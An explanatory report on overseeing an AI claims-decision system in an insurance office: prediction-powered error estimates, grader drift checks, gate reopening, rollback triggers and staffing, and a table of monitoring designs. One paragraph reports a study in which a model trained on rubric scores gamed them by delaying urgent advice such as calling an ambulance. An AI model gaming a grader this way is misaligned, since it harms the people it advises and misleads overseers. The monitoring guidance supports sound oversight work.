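Prediction-powered inference uses the human sample to correct the AI grades. It starts with the share of all claims that the AI grader marks wrong, then adds the share that examiners find wrong in the sample minus the share that the grader marks wrong there. Suppose the grader marks 85 of the 5,000 claims wrong, or 1.7%. In the random sample of 250, it marks 4 wrong and examiners find 5. The difference is 1 in 250, or 0.4 percentage points, so the estimated error rate is 2.1%.

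A biased grader does not bias this estimate, because the human sample reveals the bias. The AI grades make the estimate more precise, by an amount that depends on how closely they follow the human ones. If 2% of decisions are wrong, and the grader catches 60% of those and flags one correct decision in 200, the 250 human checks can be as informative as about 420 without the AI grades. If it catches only 20% and flags one correct decision in 50, they are equivalent to about 257. Both figures assume that the office gives the AI grades the best possible weight. PPI++, a version of this method, sets the weight from the data, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), which also notes that most methods of this kind assume that people choose which cases to label without regard to earlier results.

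Prediction-powered inference estimates how many decisions are wrong, but not which ones. It also can't correct for errors the grader misses if the human-reviewed sample is too small to contain any of them.

The office has to monitor the grader too. If the share of claims it marks wrong suddenly falls, the drafts may have improved or the grader may have become more lenient. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend having it mark a fixed set of old cases again, because if those marks change, the grader has changed. They pair this with human review of new cases, since a grader can remain consistent on old cases and still fail on a new kind.

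### Changes that should reopen a gate

Reopening a gate means repeating the tests that justified less review, with the earlier level of review in place until the system passes. An office should do this whenever the system making decisions is no longer the one it tested. Examples include a new model from the supplier, rewritten instructions or a new tool for sending payments, even if the product keeps its name. For a small change, such as a new letterhead, the office could instead run the old and new versions on the same recent claims and have an examiner compare the results without knowing which version produced which.

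The comparison needs claims that nobody used to develop the new version. If the office tries 20 sets of instructions and keeps the one an AI grader scores highest, it may select for errors the grader misses. In a study described by Abou Mrad and colleagues, a model trained on scores from a list of criteria learned to delay the decisive instruction, such as calling an ambulance, and make up the lost points with extra advice. Its answers were less appropriate than before the training when judged by physicians' separate criteria.

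When a new kind of case appears, full review should resume only for cases of that kind. If the insurer starts to cover electric bicycles, examiners should review every bicycle claim until there are enough to test, while the other small claims stay under sampled review. A rise in the number of familiar claims need not bring back full review, but the office will have to do more random checks if it wants to check the same share of claims.

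People who submit claims may also learn what goes unchecked. Once a repair shop notices that nobody questions bills under £200, it can split a £380 job into two bills of £190. The AI may handle both bills correctly as submitted, so its measured error rate would not change. The office should track the number of claims just below the limit and reopen the gate if that number grows. Examiners should also phone some of the repair shops in the random sample, because a convincing false invoice would pass a blind review of the file alone.

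### Rollback triggers and the staff to act on them

An office should write its rollback triggers before it reduces review, because people may want to protect the savings afterwards. Triggers for restoring review at once for the affected type of claim include a single serious error of a kind listed in advance, the return of a known fault, and the discovery that the supplier has changed the model without notice. A month without random checks should also be a trigger, because the office then has no evidence that the system still works.

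Because some CUSUM alarms will be false, the office should do a quick second check before restoring review. It could check another 500 small claims within two weeks and restore review if it finds eight or more errors. Under that rule, it would restore review about 78% of the time if the error rate had doubled from 1% to 2%, and about 13% of the time if the rate were still 1%. Good scores from an AI grader should not cancel a rollback. Abou Mrad and colleagues would reverse a change when clinical performance falls short, even if the grader's scores have improved.

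An office can find it hard to staff a rollback to full review. Under sampled review, it may have only half of one examiner's time, which is about what the 250 random checks take each month if each blind decision takes 15 minutes. Reviewing all 5,000 small claims at six minutes each takes 500 hours a month, which requires four examiners with 125 hours each for this work. If the fault began two months earlier, rechecking the decisions already released adds 10,000 claims and 1,000 hours. To finish that backlog in three months while reviewing new claims, the office needs nearly seven examiners.

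The office can reduce that number by rechecking the largest payments and refusals first, or by holding new decisions in a queue, though claimants then wait longer. It may be able to reinstall the earlier version of the AI if the supplier still offers it. Otherwise it needs an agreement that names the people who will return from other work. Those people should do some of the monthly blind checks to stay in practice. The office can also rehearse by putting one day's claims back under full review without warning and timing the work.

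Few organisations seem to plan how they will monitor AI after release. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found such a plan for only 9% of AI health products registered with the FDA.

### Which design suits each stage

The table lists monitoring designs that can reveal a decline at each stage of review. Random checks of released work remain useful at every later stage, but no single design can detect all of rare errors, confident errors and changes in people's behaviour.

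| Stage | Design | Declines it can detect | Declines it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Compare the AI with unaided examiners, then check disputes and a random share of agreements | More AI errors on current cases | Changes that begin once staff see the drafts |
| Full review | Blind second decisions on a random sample, plus seeded errors | More AI errors, or a lower catch rate | Changes that begin only when review ends |
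| Full review, just before a reduction | Skip ordinary review for a random share of low-risk claims and check them blind before release | Errors caused by the loss of examiners' other work | Errors in high-risk claims, and reactions to a change across the whole office |
| Retrospective review | Check every released decision, with branches changing over on random dates | Effects of the change on staff and claimants | Errors that reviewers overlook, and harm that builds up slowly |
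| Sampled review | Blind random checks with a CUSUM chart | A lasting rise in common errors | Rare serious errors, and changes in small groups |
| Sampled review | Extra checks on high-risk groups | Serious errors in those groups | Serious errors elsewhere |
| Exception-only review | Check flagged claims only | More errors among flagged claims | All errors made with high confidence |
| Exception-only review | Add weighted random checks of unflagged claims | More confident errors, or a flag that no longer works | Rare serious errors |
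| Any reduced stage | AI grades on every claim, corrected with a random human sample | Smaller changes in the error rate than the human sample alone could show | Rare errors that the grader also misses |
| Any reduced stage | Complaints, appeals and late outcomes | Errors that people notice or later events expose | Errors that benefit the claimant, and refusals with no later outcome |
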